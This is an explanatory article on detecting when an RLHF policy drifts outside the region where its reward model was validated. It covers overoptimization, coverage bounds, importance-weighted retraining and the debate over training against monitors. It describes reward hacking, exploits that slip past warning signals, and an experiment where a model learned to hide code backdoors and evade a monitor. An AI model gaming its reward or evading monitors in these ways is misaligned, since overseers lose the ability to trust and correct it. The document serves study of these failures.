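# Detecting when an optimized policy leaves the region where its reward proxy was validated

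## What it means for a policy to leave the region where its reward was checked

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards a goal that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. People compare pairs of outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce outputs that this network scores highly. The network's predictions can be trusted only on outputs similar to those people compared, and training changes what the model outputs. Developers therefore need a way to notice when the scores no longer reflect what people want.

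The example is an assistant that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues built at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. Their paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), gives enough detail to follow each step with numbers.

### From comparisons to a score

The researchers began with a language model already trained to imitate the summaries Reddit users write of their own posts. Such a model is a policy because it defines a probability distribution over outputs (here, summaries) for each prompt (here, a post). Hired labelers read a post with two candidate summaries and picked the better one. The published dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons.

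A reward model is a network that takes a post $x$ and a summary $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, connects those numbers to the labelers' choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean that choices should split evenly between the two summaries. A lead of 0.5 means that 62% of choices should go to the higher-scoring summary, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))$.

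The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the fit unchanged, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A score of 3 has no meaning by itself, and the average score can climb during training whether the summaries are getting better or worse.

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want. Researchers measure it against a trusted standard called the gold reward, which comes from fresh human judgements for the summarizer and from an exact checker or a larger model in other experiments.

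### Raising the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling: draw n summaries from the policy, score them all and keep the top one. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards whatever scored well. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score as they did this:

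$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model that training started from. The log ratio, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is the KL divergence from the reference policy, measured in nats. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already used the same penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used it to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep outputs near those the reward model was trained on.

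The penalty permits a good deal of movement all the same. The policy that maximises the penalised reward has a known form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The final summarizers trained with $\beta = 0.05$. Take two summaries that the reference policy is equally likely to write, with scores 0.5 apart (the 62-to-38 preference from above). The ideal policy writes the higher-scoring one $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as often. If the half-point is a mistake by the reward model, the mistake gets exactly the same multiplier. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, but it is the direction they move in. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual reward models for robots, uses the formula to predict before training which outcomes optimization will amplify.

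The larger final summarization policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, ended 14 nats from its reference policy, and the smaller one, with 1.3 billion, ended 18 nats away. At 14 nats, a typical output is roughly a million times more likely under the trained policy than under the reference, which over a 48-token summary is a factor of about 1.3 per token on average. Best-of-n sampling stays much closer to the reference, at $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, or 3.2 nats for n = 64.

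### Overoptimization

To find out how far they could optimize against the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of it with varying KL penalties, and asked labelers to compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. One of the most heavily optimized policies, with a KL divergence of about 250 nats, summarized a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics. Its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended in a misspelled plea for help. The published samples from this policy follow much the same template regardless of the post's topic.

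This is called overoptimization, meaning that continued training raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) later fitted curves to the rise and fall of the gold reward. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, whereas an overoptimized policy scores higher on new prompts too, because the flaw is in the proxy reward itself. Scoring the policy on held-out posts with the same reward model will therefore not expose the problem.

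*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a stricter bar for failure, reserving "reward hacking" for cases where the true reward drops below that of the policy from which optimization began. By that standard, a summarizer whose true reward has fallen from its peak but is still above its starting level is overoptimized but is not reward hacking.

Training amplifies reward exploits, which are outputs that the proxy scores well above their gold reward. Exploits can be mundane. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

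### Three meanings of "validated region"

The validated region is the set of prompts and outputs on which somebody compared the proxy with gold judgements and found it accurate enough. In practice, this idea goes by various names and can mean similarity to the labelled data, coverage by the labelled data, or actual agreement between the proxy and gold judgements.

The intuitive definition of the region is based on similarity. A summary is inside if it resembles summaries that labelers judged, either in its wording or in the network's internal representation of it. The gymnastics summary is plainly outside by this definition.

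Coverage is about probability. The density ratio of an output is how many times likelier it is under the policy than in the data on which people checked the proxy. If no output has a ratio above ten, the proxy's average error on the policy's outputs is at most ten times its average error on the checked data. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a version of this that needs only the average squared ratio:

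$$|\text{proxy value} - \text{gold value}| \le C\sqrt{L}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(\text{density ratio})^2\big]}$$

$L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution, with rewards scaled to between 0 and 1. The ratio covers prompts as well as outputs, so moving the summarizer from Reddit posts to news articles raises $C$ even if the policy does not change.

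Suppose all the labelled summaries came from the reference policy. For best-of-64 sampling, $C$ is then about 5.7, which is small enough to give a usable guarantee if the reward model is good. For a policy 14 nats away, $C$ is at least $e^{7}$, around 1,100, because $C^2$ is at least $e^{\text{KL}}$. Multiplying an error bound by 1,100 makes it too loose to be useful on a scale from 0 to 1, unless the reward model is almost perfect. (Some of Stiennon and colleagues' labels covered outputs of earlier optimized policies, which probably makes the true $C$ lower.) Yet labelers still preferred the 14-nat policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, after a correction for length. A proxy may therefore keep working outside the covered region, even though the guarantee no longer holds there.

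Whether raising the proxy helps anyone depends on how well the proxy agrees with human judgment. That agreement can hold on material unlike the data used to validate the proxy, and it can fail on material that resembles that data. For example, the larger reward model was trained only on Reddit posts, yet it agreed with labelers on 66.5% of comparisons between summaries of news articles, close to the 66.9% rate at which labelers agreed with each other.

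In the other direction, the researchers took reference summaries from a subreddit where people share embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?", which makes them worse because these posters are not asking for advice. The smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two times in three, presumably because so many good summaries of other posts end with a question like that. The larger model mostly got this right, but in roughly 42% of cases it scored a post's title repeated twice above the title given once. These errors occurred on summaries made up entirely of familiar words.

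*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives what is probably the standard account, that strong optimization pushes the policy into regions thinly represented in the evaluator's training data, where the proxy becomes unreliable. This fits the gymnastics summary well, but not the tacked-on question, where the error was present before any policy was optimized.

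A reward model can also agree well with the checked data on average and still mislead the optimized policy. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain type of summary once in a million tries, and the reward model wrongly scores that type one point above all other summaries, which all get the same score. The labelled set of about 130,000 summaries most likely contains none of this type, so the error doesn't affect the reward model's measured accuracy. At $\beta = 0.05$ the ideal policy multiplies the type's relative weight by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and then writes almost nothing else. This case is extreme, but it shows why Liu and colleagues conclude that held-out accuracy is not sufficient and that the reward model has to be right about the outputs that optimization will favour.

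### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split it into four mechanisms:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for lucky noise. Picking basketball players on height alone is the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019).
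- Extremal: selection pushes into territory where the relationship seen in ordinary cases no longer holds, as when longer answers are better throughout the labelled data and then stop being better.
- Causal: proxy and goal move together for some indirect reason, and acting on the proxy leaves the goal where it was. Informative summaries tend to be long, but padding a summary does not inform anyone.
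- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, works the measure to its advantage.

Only the extremal mechanism by definition involves leaving the region where the reward was checked. Gao and colleagues argue that it is also the main cause of the eventual decline in gold reward. They reason that in a simple regressional model, with a normally distributed gold reward and independent normal noise, each extra point of proxy reward still brings a fixed positive fraction of a point of gold reward. That fraction is the variance of the gold reward divided by the combined variance of the gold reward and the noise. Noise of this kind therefore makes gold reward rise more slowly than proxy reward, but doesn't make it fall. If they are right, a detector of unfamiliar outputs targets the main cause of the decline. Causal failures are harder for such a detector to catch, since a padded summary can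 look a lot like the long, good ones in the labelled set.

### Signals that need no new labels

Researchers have proposed three main signals for detecting when a policy leaves the validated region. Ensemble disagreement is the spread of scores that separately trained reward models assign to the same output. A wide spread suggests that the labels did not determine the score, but an error shared by all the models produces no spread. An out-of-distribution score is meant to measure how much an output differs from the training data. KL divergence from the reference policy measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved overall.

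Out-of-distribution scores are meant to measure similarity. KL divergence is a rough measure of coverage, provided the labelled outputs came from something close to the reference policy. Ensemble disagreement is closer to a measure of similarity, since it depends on how tightly the labelled examples constrain the score of a new one. None of the three uses a gold judgement of the output in question, which saves labelling but means that none measures agreement directly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends monitoring KL divergence together with held-out preference accuracy and reward-model calibration, the last two of which need labels.

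A useful signal also has to separate epistemic uncertainty from label noise. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more labels reduce it. If no labeler has seen the gymnastics style of summary, a few dozen comparisons would settle how people feel about it. Label noise is variation in the judgements themselves. For a post by a bride anxious about dress shopping, four labelers chose a summary that caught the general situation but contained an inaccuracy, and three chose an accurate one that missed the point. More labels would measure that split more precisely but would not remove it.

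Noise in human comparisons can also be mistaken for proxy failure. The larger reward model agreed with labelers on 69.7% of comparisons between outputs of the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation-trained policy, but on only 62.3% for the policy trained with human feedback. Agreement among the labelers themselves fell from 70.8% to about 60% (give or take 6 points) over the same change, so it is more likely that the optimized summaries were harder for anyone to tell apart.

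The long-standing remedy for a failing proxy is to collect judgements on what the policy writes now and retrain the reward model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* already included periodic retraining on fresh samples. Stiennon and colleagues trained their last reward model on more than 8,000 comparisons between outputs of policies that had drifted 9 and 19 nats. The final policies were then trained against that model and ended at 14 and 18 nats. They say they chose which policies to sample by what seemed best at the time, without a systematic plan. Their labels took thousands of hours of work, whereas a signal computed by machine costs very little per output. It remains a question whether developers can use such a signal to decide when to collect new judgements, before the proxy fails.

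## The case for watching the proxy and asking for new labels in time

Developers can update the proxy during training, whereas arguments from Goodhart's law usually assume it stays fixed as the policy optimizes harder against it. When developers detect drift, they can collect judgements on the policy's current outputs, retrain the reward model and continue. On this view, the gymnastics summary shows what happens without those updates, so it is weak evidence about training that includes them.

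*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents on learned rewards, argues for giving feedback during training. In early experiments, agents learned to exploit frozen reward models, whose loopholes stay open without new feedback. Feedback during training lets the reward model adapt to the situations the agent now reaches, and lets users spot an exploit and rate it lower. Because timely feedback could otherwise be prohibitively expensive, the agenda also proposes that the agent help decide when it needs feedback, for instance by using uncertainty estimates.

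Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the broader claim that when future agents learn mostly from their own experience, a reward function with the wrong target "can often be incrementally corrected over time by trial and error". In their example, people show concern about an agent that maximises paperclips, and the reward function changes before paperclip production consumes the Earth's resources. They compare this to people revising the goals they set each other when they see someone gaming them, and concede that it does not guarantee perfect alignment. They offer no experiment or bound in support. A reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, "strenuously" rejects the idea that researchers already know in outline how to make such agents follow human wishes. The two sides mostly disagree about whether people will notice in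 time and still be able to change the reward, and the paperclip example assumes that they will.

### When single failures are recoverable

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the Reddit summarizer, gives a more careful version in *low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only the average over a period much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain matters. This rules out AI systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources. In a low-stakes situation, a shift in the inputs does limited damage because, although the system may make poor decisions at first, "if we keep retraining on the new data then it will eventually adapt".

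In his formal version, $\rho$ is the most harm that one decision can do, and the latency $k$ is the number of decisions made before training catches up with the data. The goal is that after $T$ decisions, the system's total shortfall compared with an aligned system is at most a constant times $\rho k \sqrt{T}$. The average shortfall per decision is then at most a constant times $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks as $T$ grows.

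If the constant is 1 and the latency is 1,000 decisions, the bound is uninformative for the first million decisions, because it allows the worst possible average shortfall, $\rho$. After 100 million decisions, it allows a tenth of that. Halving the latency halves the bound, so the speed of noticing, labelling and retraining matters as much as the size of each mistake.

Nothing in this argument needs a warning signal, since the retraining never stops. Signals come in only as a way to save on labels.

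Christiano acknowledges gaps in the argument. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for convex losses, which neural networks do not have. He expects networks to behave similarly and says the experiments he knows of are consistent with that. The derivation also assumes a perfect objective, but a labeler may misjudge an output. He notes that even a low-stakes world could go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that humans cannot understand. He presents low stakes as a subproblem worth solving first and leaves catastrophes as the other part of alignment. A commenter on the post is more optimistic and thinks existing techniques justify considering the low-stakes problem solved, but expects nothing close to a formal proof.

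The assumption fits a summarizer's training run rather well, because a bad summary written during training harms nobody and developers can go back to a saved copy of the policy. It fits less well once outputs reach users, or if the policy is an agent that acts on live systems while it trains.

### The loop, step by step

For the summarizer, the procedure would look something like this:

1. Every few hundred updates, the developer samples several hundred summaries from the current policy.
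2. A script computes the warning signals: ensemble disagreement and an out-of-distribution score for each summary, and the KL divergence for the batch.
3. The script compares the signals with thresholds that the developer set in advance, such as the level of disagreement that only 1% of the already checked summaries exceed.
4. If the signals cross their thresholds, training pauses and labelers compare some of the current summaries. These should include a few random ones, because labels on flagged summaries alone cannot reveal what the signals missed.
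5. The developer retrains the reward model on old and new comparisons together, then tests it on new comparisons held back for the purpose.
6. Training resumes from the current policy, or from a copy saved before the drift, with thresholds recomputed on the enlarged data.

A low threshold wastes labels on summaries the proxy already scores correctly, but a high one lets the policy train longer on bad scores, which adds to the latency in Christiano's bound. Stiennon and colleagues carried out a version of the last three steps and used their judgement to decide when.

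### How far a check carries over

The coverage bound that Tang and colleagues prove follows from a short calculation, which also shows why fresh labels help and how often developers might need them. Let $D$ be the distribution of the checked data, $\pi$ the distribution that the current policy produces, $w = \pi/D$ the density ratio, and $\Delta$ the absolute gap between proxy and gold reward on one output. Then

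$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta] = \mathbb{E}_{D}[w\,\Delta] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}[\Delta^2]} = C\,e$$

The first equality rewrites an average over the policy's outputs as a weighted average over the checked data. The inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz, and $e$ is the proxy's root-mean-square error on the checked data. The mean squared density ratio, $C^2$, equals 1 when the policy's outputs have the same distribution as the checked data.

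Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and $e = 0.1$. If $C^2 = 4$, the proxy's average error on the policy's outputs is at most 0.2. If $C^2 = 100$, the bound is 1.0, which any proxy satisfies. For best-of-64 sampling, $C$ is about 5.7, so the bound is about 0.57.

A better method cannot remove the dependence on coverage. Huang, Block and colleagues prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) that every method of using an imperfect reward model will, in some case, fall short of a policy with the given coverage by at least $C\,e/4$, provided $C^2$ is at least 16. This is a worst case, and they note that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality, so a real proxy can do much better than the bound. They also give an algorithm that penalises $C^2$ directly.

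Fresh labels help because they change $D$. If a fraction $a$ of the checked outputs comes from the current policy, neither the density ratio nor $C^2$ can exceed $1/a$. With $e$ still 0.1, the bound is 0.14 if half of the checks are fresh and 0.32 if a tenth are. Both bounds hold however far the policy has moved from where it started.

The benefit of correcting in stages can be large. If outputs vary along a single normally distributed dimension and training shifts the average, a shift of 14 nats, the distance the larger summarizer moved, is 5.3 standard deviations. Making that shift in one stage gives a $C^2$ of about 1.4 trillion. Splitting it into five equal stages, with new labels after each one, gives a $C^2$ of about 3.1 per stage and a bound of 0.18, provided each round of labels brings the error on the new outputs back down to 0.1. Language doesn't vary along one dimension, so the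 number of stages shouldn't be taken literally, but the calculation shows why optimists think a series of small, checked shifts can take a policy further than one large shift can.

### What the guarantee needs

The gold labels have to be right. If labelers share a misconception, the reward model can learn it perfectly, and then $e$ looks small while the real error is large. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a developer who estimates $e$ from them first has to put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale.

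The checked data also has to cover everything the policy might write. Language models meet this condition in theory because they normally give every possible string some probability, but very rare outputs will be missing from any labelled set. This gap appears in the formula only as a large $C$.

$C$ is hard to measure. When the labelled outputs come from a known model, a developer can compute the density ratio for each one and average the squares, but summaries written by people have no such probability to compute. Even with a known model, the average may be unreliable. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out, in a study of rare-event sampling, that rare outputs with very large ratios tend to dominate second moments. The labelled set may contain none of these outputs.

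Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) give an example using coin tosses in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. The data are runs of 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The true $C^2$ is $1.16^{100}$, or about 2.8 million. Yet the spread estimated from the data stays fairly small up to a million runs, which wrongly suggests that the estimate has settled. Runs with around 85 heads contribute most to $C^2$, and a fair coin produces 85 or more heads about once in four trillion runs.

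Developers of language models can estimate $C^2$ more easily because they can sample from the policy as well as from the data. $C^2$ equals the plain average of the density ratio over the policy's outputs. The 70% coin produces 85 or more heads about once in 2,500 runs, so the estimate is still noisy but no longer hopeless.

A high KL divergence can show that the guarantee no longer applies, but a low one can't show that it still does. Since $C^2$ is at least $e^{\text{KL}}$, a policy that has moved more than 1.4 nats from the checked data must have a $C^2$ above 4. However, $C^2$ can be infinite even when the divergence is finite.

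### Correcting the reward model without new labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how much can be done with the old labels alone. They begin with a statistical problem that more labels from the original policy would not solve. Imagine fitting a straight line to a curve. The best line depends on where the data points lie, and adding points at the left end will not improve the fit at the right. A reward model is in the same position if no setting of its parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. With unlimited comparisons from the starting policy, it converges to the best fit for that policy's outputs, which is generally not the best fit for the trained policy's outputs. Statisticians call such an estimator inconsistent, meaning that it does not approach the right answer even with endless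 data. (If the network could represent human preferences exactly, this particular problem would disappear.)

Their repair is importance weighting. When they retrain the reward model, each old comparison counts in proportion to how much likelier its two outputs have become:

$$w(x,y_1,y_2) = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

The probability that a labeler prefers one output to the other is the same whichever policy wrote them, so it cancels out of the weight. On average, the weighted loss on old comparisons equals the ordinary loss on comparisons of the current policy's outputs. The method alternates between training the policy for 100,000 samples and retraining the reward model, and each time it resets the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy.

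An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold judgements for both the training labels and the final evaluation. The experiments used the open model families Pythia and Qwen, and the win rates below are against reference responses.

| Task and model | Standard training | Corrected, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
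| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several runs. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge instead, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

Importance weighting probably explains little of these sizeable gains. Raw weights vary so much that Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 in all their main language-model experiments. If both summaries in a pair have become a million times likelier, the pair's raw weight is a trillion, which this reduces to about 1.03. The reward model therefore trains on almost the same data as before. In a single-run comparison, standard training won 59.6% of the time, and moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6%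 after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Most of the improvement came from letting the policy move further in stages while still using the original reward model. The best evidence for weighting itself is a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where Ackermann and colleagues used the raw weights. There the policy got close to the optimum in three rounds, while standard training stalled.

The limits of raw weights are fairly easy to estimate. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews results showing that weighted averages are reliable when the number of samples is far above $C^2$. A common rule of thumb treats $N$ weighted samples as equivalent to about $N/C^2$ ordinary ones. Each comparison involves two outputs, so the divisor becomes $C^4$. The 64,832 comparisons in the Reddit dataset would then be equivalent to roughly 4,000 ordinary ones at $C^2 = 4$, and to about six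 at $C^2 = 100$.

Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the number of samples needed is often close to the exponential of the KL divergence, which is again twice as large for pairs. By that estimate, the 278,496 comparisons used by Ackermann and colleagues would support raw weights out to about 6 nats. The Reddit summarizers ended at 14 and 18 nats. Past about 6 nats, a handful of comparisons carry nearly all the weight, and if none of them includes the kind of output the policy now tends to produce, new human judgements are needed to find out whether people like it.

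## The case that exploits gather where the warning signals are quiet

The correction loop depends on a warning signal firing when the proxy fails. Sceptics object that training favours exploits that trigger no warning. Labelers judge the exploits that do trigger one, and developers then repair the reward model, but the policy keeps earning reward from the rest. The exploits in the finished policy will therefore mostly be those that the signals missed, even if the signals catch most exploits in a trial.

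### What is left after the repairs

Suppose the summarizer's reward model has 100 families of exploits, such as tacked-on questions and repeated titles, and training finds them one at a time in random order. Ninety-five trigger the alarm, and the developer repairs each one. The other five don't trigger it, and they split the 95 into six groups (those found before the first silent family, those found between the first and second, and so on). Because the order is random, the groups are the same size on average, so the developer should expect 95/6, or about 16, successful alarms before the first silent failure.

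A good detection record is only weak evidence that the monitor has no blind spots. This monitor has a 58% chance of catching all of the first ten exploits, while a flawless one would be certain to catch them, so a perfect record favours the flawless monitor by odds of only 1.7 to 1. Once an exploit that triggers no alarm dominates the policy's behaviour, the alarms may stop altogether, which is also what the developer would see if the reward model had become reliable.

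The example assumes that each repair fixes only one family. If each repair also had a 10% chance of fixing each silent family, about one of the five would remain unfixed after 16 repairs. The two sides probably disagree here mainly about how far repairs generalise.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a reason to expect poor generalisation. In its example, programmers build an AI to make people happy and find it planning to give them heroin. They add a penalty for that, and the AI turns to cocaine, then to inventing a new drug, then to paying humans to administer heroin. The banned plan scored well, and the most similar plans that are still allowed score nearly as well. The argument holds only if the system searches for high scores, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbouring options, and nobody has specified exactly what people value. Training a policy against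 a reward model plausibly meets all three conditions. For example, if new labels teach the reward model to give lower scores to summaries that end with "What should I do?", the policy may switch to "Any advice?"

In a comment on that page, Christiano agrees that maximising something while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", but he doubts that reasonable people would build such a system. A retrained reward model is less brittle than a list of bans, because a few examples can teach it that people dislike irrelevant questions in general. Arbital's answer is that human-labelled examples are unlikely to cover every dimension of what people care about.

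Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds a worry in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. A smarter system has more options, so a problem may come back after a first patch has suppressed it. In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the further claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then.

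### A monitor as a test and a monitor as a penalty

When the warning signal is part of the reward, optimization selects much more strongly for exploits that barely trigger it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider it intractable to characterise every way of exploiting a reward model, so they subtract a measure of unfamiliarity from each candidate's score in best-of-n sampling. If developers trained a policy on a score of this kind, lowering an exploit's penalty by half a point would help it as much as raising its proxy reward by half a point. At the summarizer's setting of $\beta$, the ideal policy would write an exploit with a penalty half a point smaller about 22,000 times as often as an otherwise equal one.

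The penalty favors good summaries over exploits with strong warning signals, as intended. But it doesn't favor a good summary over an exploit whose warning signals are equally weak, so the exploit wins because its proxy reward is inflated. Yudkowsky makes much the same point about detectors of bad reasoning, saying that optimizing against one selects partly for better thoughts and partly for "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect".

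Standard RLHF subtracts KL divergence from the reward, so the policy is already trained to keep this warning signal low. A low KL is therefore partly a result of the penalty, which makes it weaker evidence that the proxy still works.

A monitor that developers use only as a test is less exposed to this problem. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, imagines developers with a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce a misaligned AI (one that doesn't pursue what its developers intended). They have a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass and 90% of misaligned AIs fail, but a small change to a failing AI's weights can make it pass.

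If the developers penalise failing the test during training, MacDermott thinks the result will probably be aligned only 10% of the time, because AIs that would have been detectably misaligned become undetectably misaligned. He grants that this is an intuition about how training behaves. If the developers instead test finished AIs, discard the failures and start again with another idea, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a passing AI is aligned. Out of 100 AIs, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones pass, so that chance is 50%. Getting an AI that passes takes between five and six training runs on average.

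Commenters on the post dispute the set-up. One expects the ideas to succeed or fail together, because alignment may turn out to be easy or hard in general. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every idea works 20% of the time and a 50% chance that none ever works. The overall success rate is still 10%, but an AI that passes is aligned only about 35% of the time. Another commenter points out that training on the test may also change how many AIs are aligned in the first place. If it raised that share to 60% and made the test worthless, the developers would still do better than the 50% they get from testing alone.

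The correction loop falls somewhere between a test and a penalty. It does not directly reward outputs that leave the warning signals quiet, but the developer keeps training the same policy instead of starting afresh, so the effect of removing exploits that trigger the signals accumulates. This pressure toward quiet exploits is fairly weak, because a run might contain only a few dozen repairs, while a penalty acts on every output sampled in training.

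Writers on AI safety forums disagree about whether developers should ever train on a detector. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), says never to, because an AI trained on the technique that exposes its misbehaviour learns to defeat that technique. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda objects that all such training optimizes some proxy for good behaviour, and that experiments have to settle which proxies can take the pressure. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), which collects much of this debate, quotes Bronson Schoen's response that the essential thing is to hold out a detector that nobody has trained against. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.)

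Nanda distinguishes two ways of training on a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. If the probe stays frozen, developers can probably fit a new one afterwards and use it as a check. But training seems likely to remove whatever any probe could detect if they refit the probe every 100 steps.

Optimists also propose using several monitors with different weaknesses. If two monitors each miss five of the 100 exploit families independently, the expected number that both miss is only 0.25. If they miss the same five, the second monitor adds nothing. Ensemble disagreement and an out-of-distribution score computed inside the reward model depend on the same labelled data, so their misses probably overlap a lot.

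Some evidence suggests that combining monitors helps. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code. The model learned to use its reasoning to get past a monitor of its code or a monitor of its reasoning when trained against either one alone, but not when trained against both at once. The experiment covers one task and a fairly old model, so joint evasion may not always be this hard to learn.

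Keeping a monitor out of training also takes care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed models' reasoning to the training signal. One of these errors went unnoticed for a long time.

### When labelers make the same mistake every time

Even when a warning signal fires, fresh labels repair the reward model only if the labelers judge the new outputs correctly. MIRI's list includes the claim that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A reward model that predicts raters' answers well must also predict these errors, so it scores outputs that mislead raters too highly.

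Suppose labelers prefer a confident summary with a factual error to an accurate but hesitant one 60% of the time, because few of them check the post. The majority of 11 labels then favours the wrong summary with probability 75%, which rises to 98% with 101 labels. The warning signals are also likely to stay low, since all the reward models learn the same preference and the summaries look like others in the labelled set.

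In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), Eli Tyre and John Wentworth debate how serious this is. Tyre notes that a version of the selection argument applies to human feedback, because raters penalise the misrepresentations they catch and reinforce those they miss. Over time, he says, this shapes accidental misrepresentation into sophisticated deception. But he asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic, when it seems that people would lose value only where it is wrong.

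Wentworth agrees that a small error would be fine if the reward model were roughly right everywhere. But he claims that human ratings are "spectacularly far off" from what people want in many situations, and that strong optimization finds those situations. Tyre accepts much of the reasoning but is unsure that it describes real systems. He suggests that ratings might be safe if raters could know everything the AI knows, and Wentworth answers "maybe".

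One commenter on the dialogue notes that if the proxy equals true value plus an independent error, selecting very hard for the proxy can still bring unlimited true value, provided that extreme values are more common in the true value than in the error. Another replies that the error is the difference between two functions, so there is no reason for it to be independent of the true value. The first commenter concedes that independence is an extremely strong assumption. That assumption looks especially doubtful for rater errors, which depend on what the output says.

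### A theorem about biased labels

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to calculate how much damage biased feedback does. Inputs arrive at random, and feedback is biased on a fraction $\alpha$ of them, the hard inputs. There are two possible worlds, whose rewards differ only on the hard inputs. A learner can query up to $n$ pairwise labels and then chooses a policy without being told which world is real. On a hard input, the label favours the truly better action with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ in the first world and $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ in the second. On all other inputs, the label is equally likely to favour either action. Choosing the best policy for the wrong world lowers average reward by $\gamma$.

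Gaikwad proves that every learner's expected shortfall, in whichever world is worse for it, is at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\, e^{-n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)}, \qquad \kappa(\varepsilon) = 4\varepsilon\,\text{artanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

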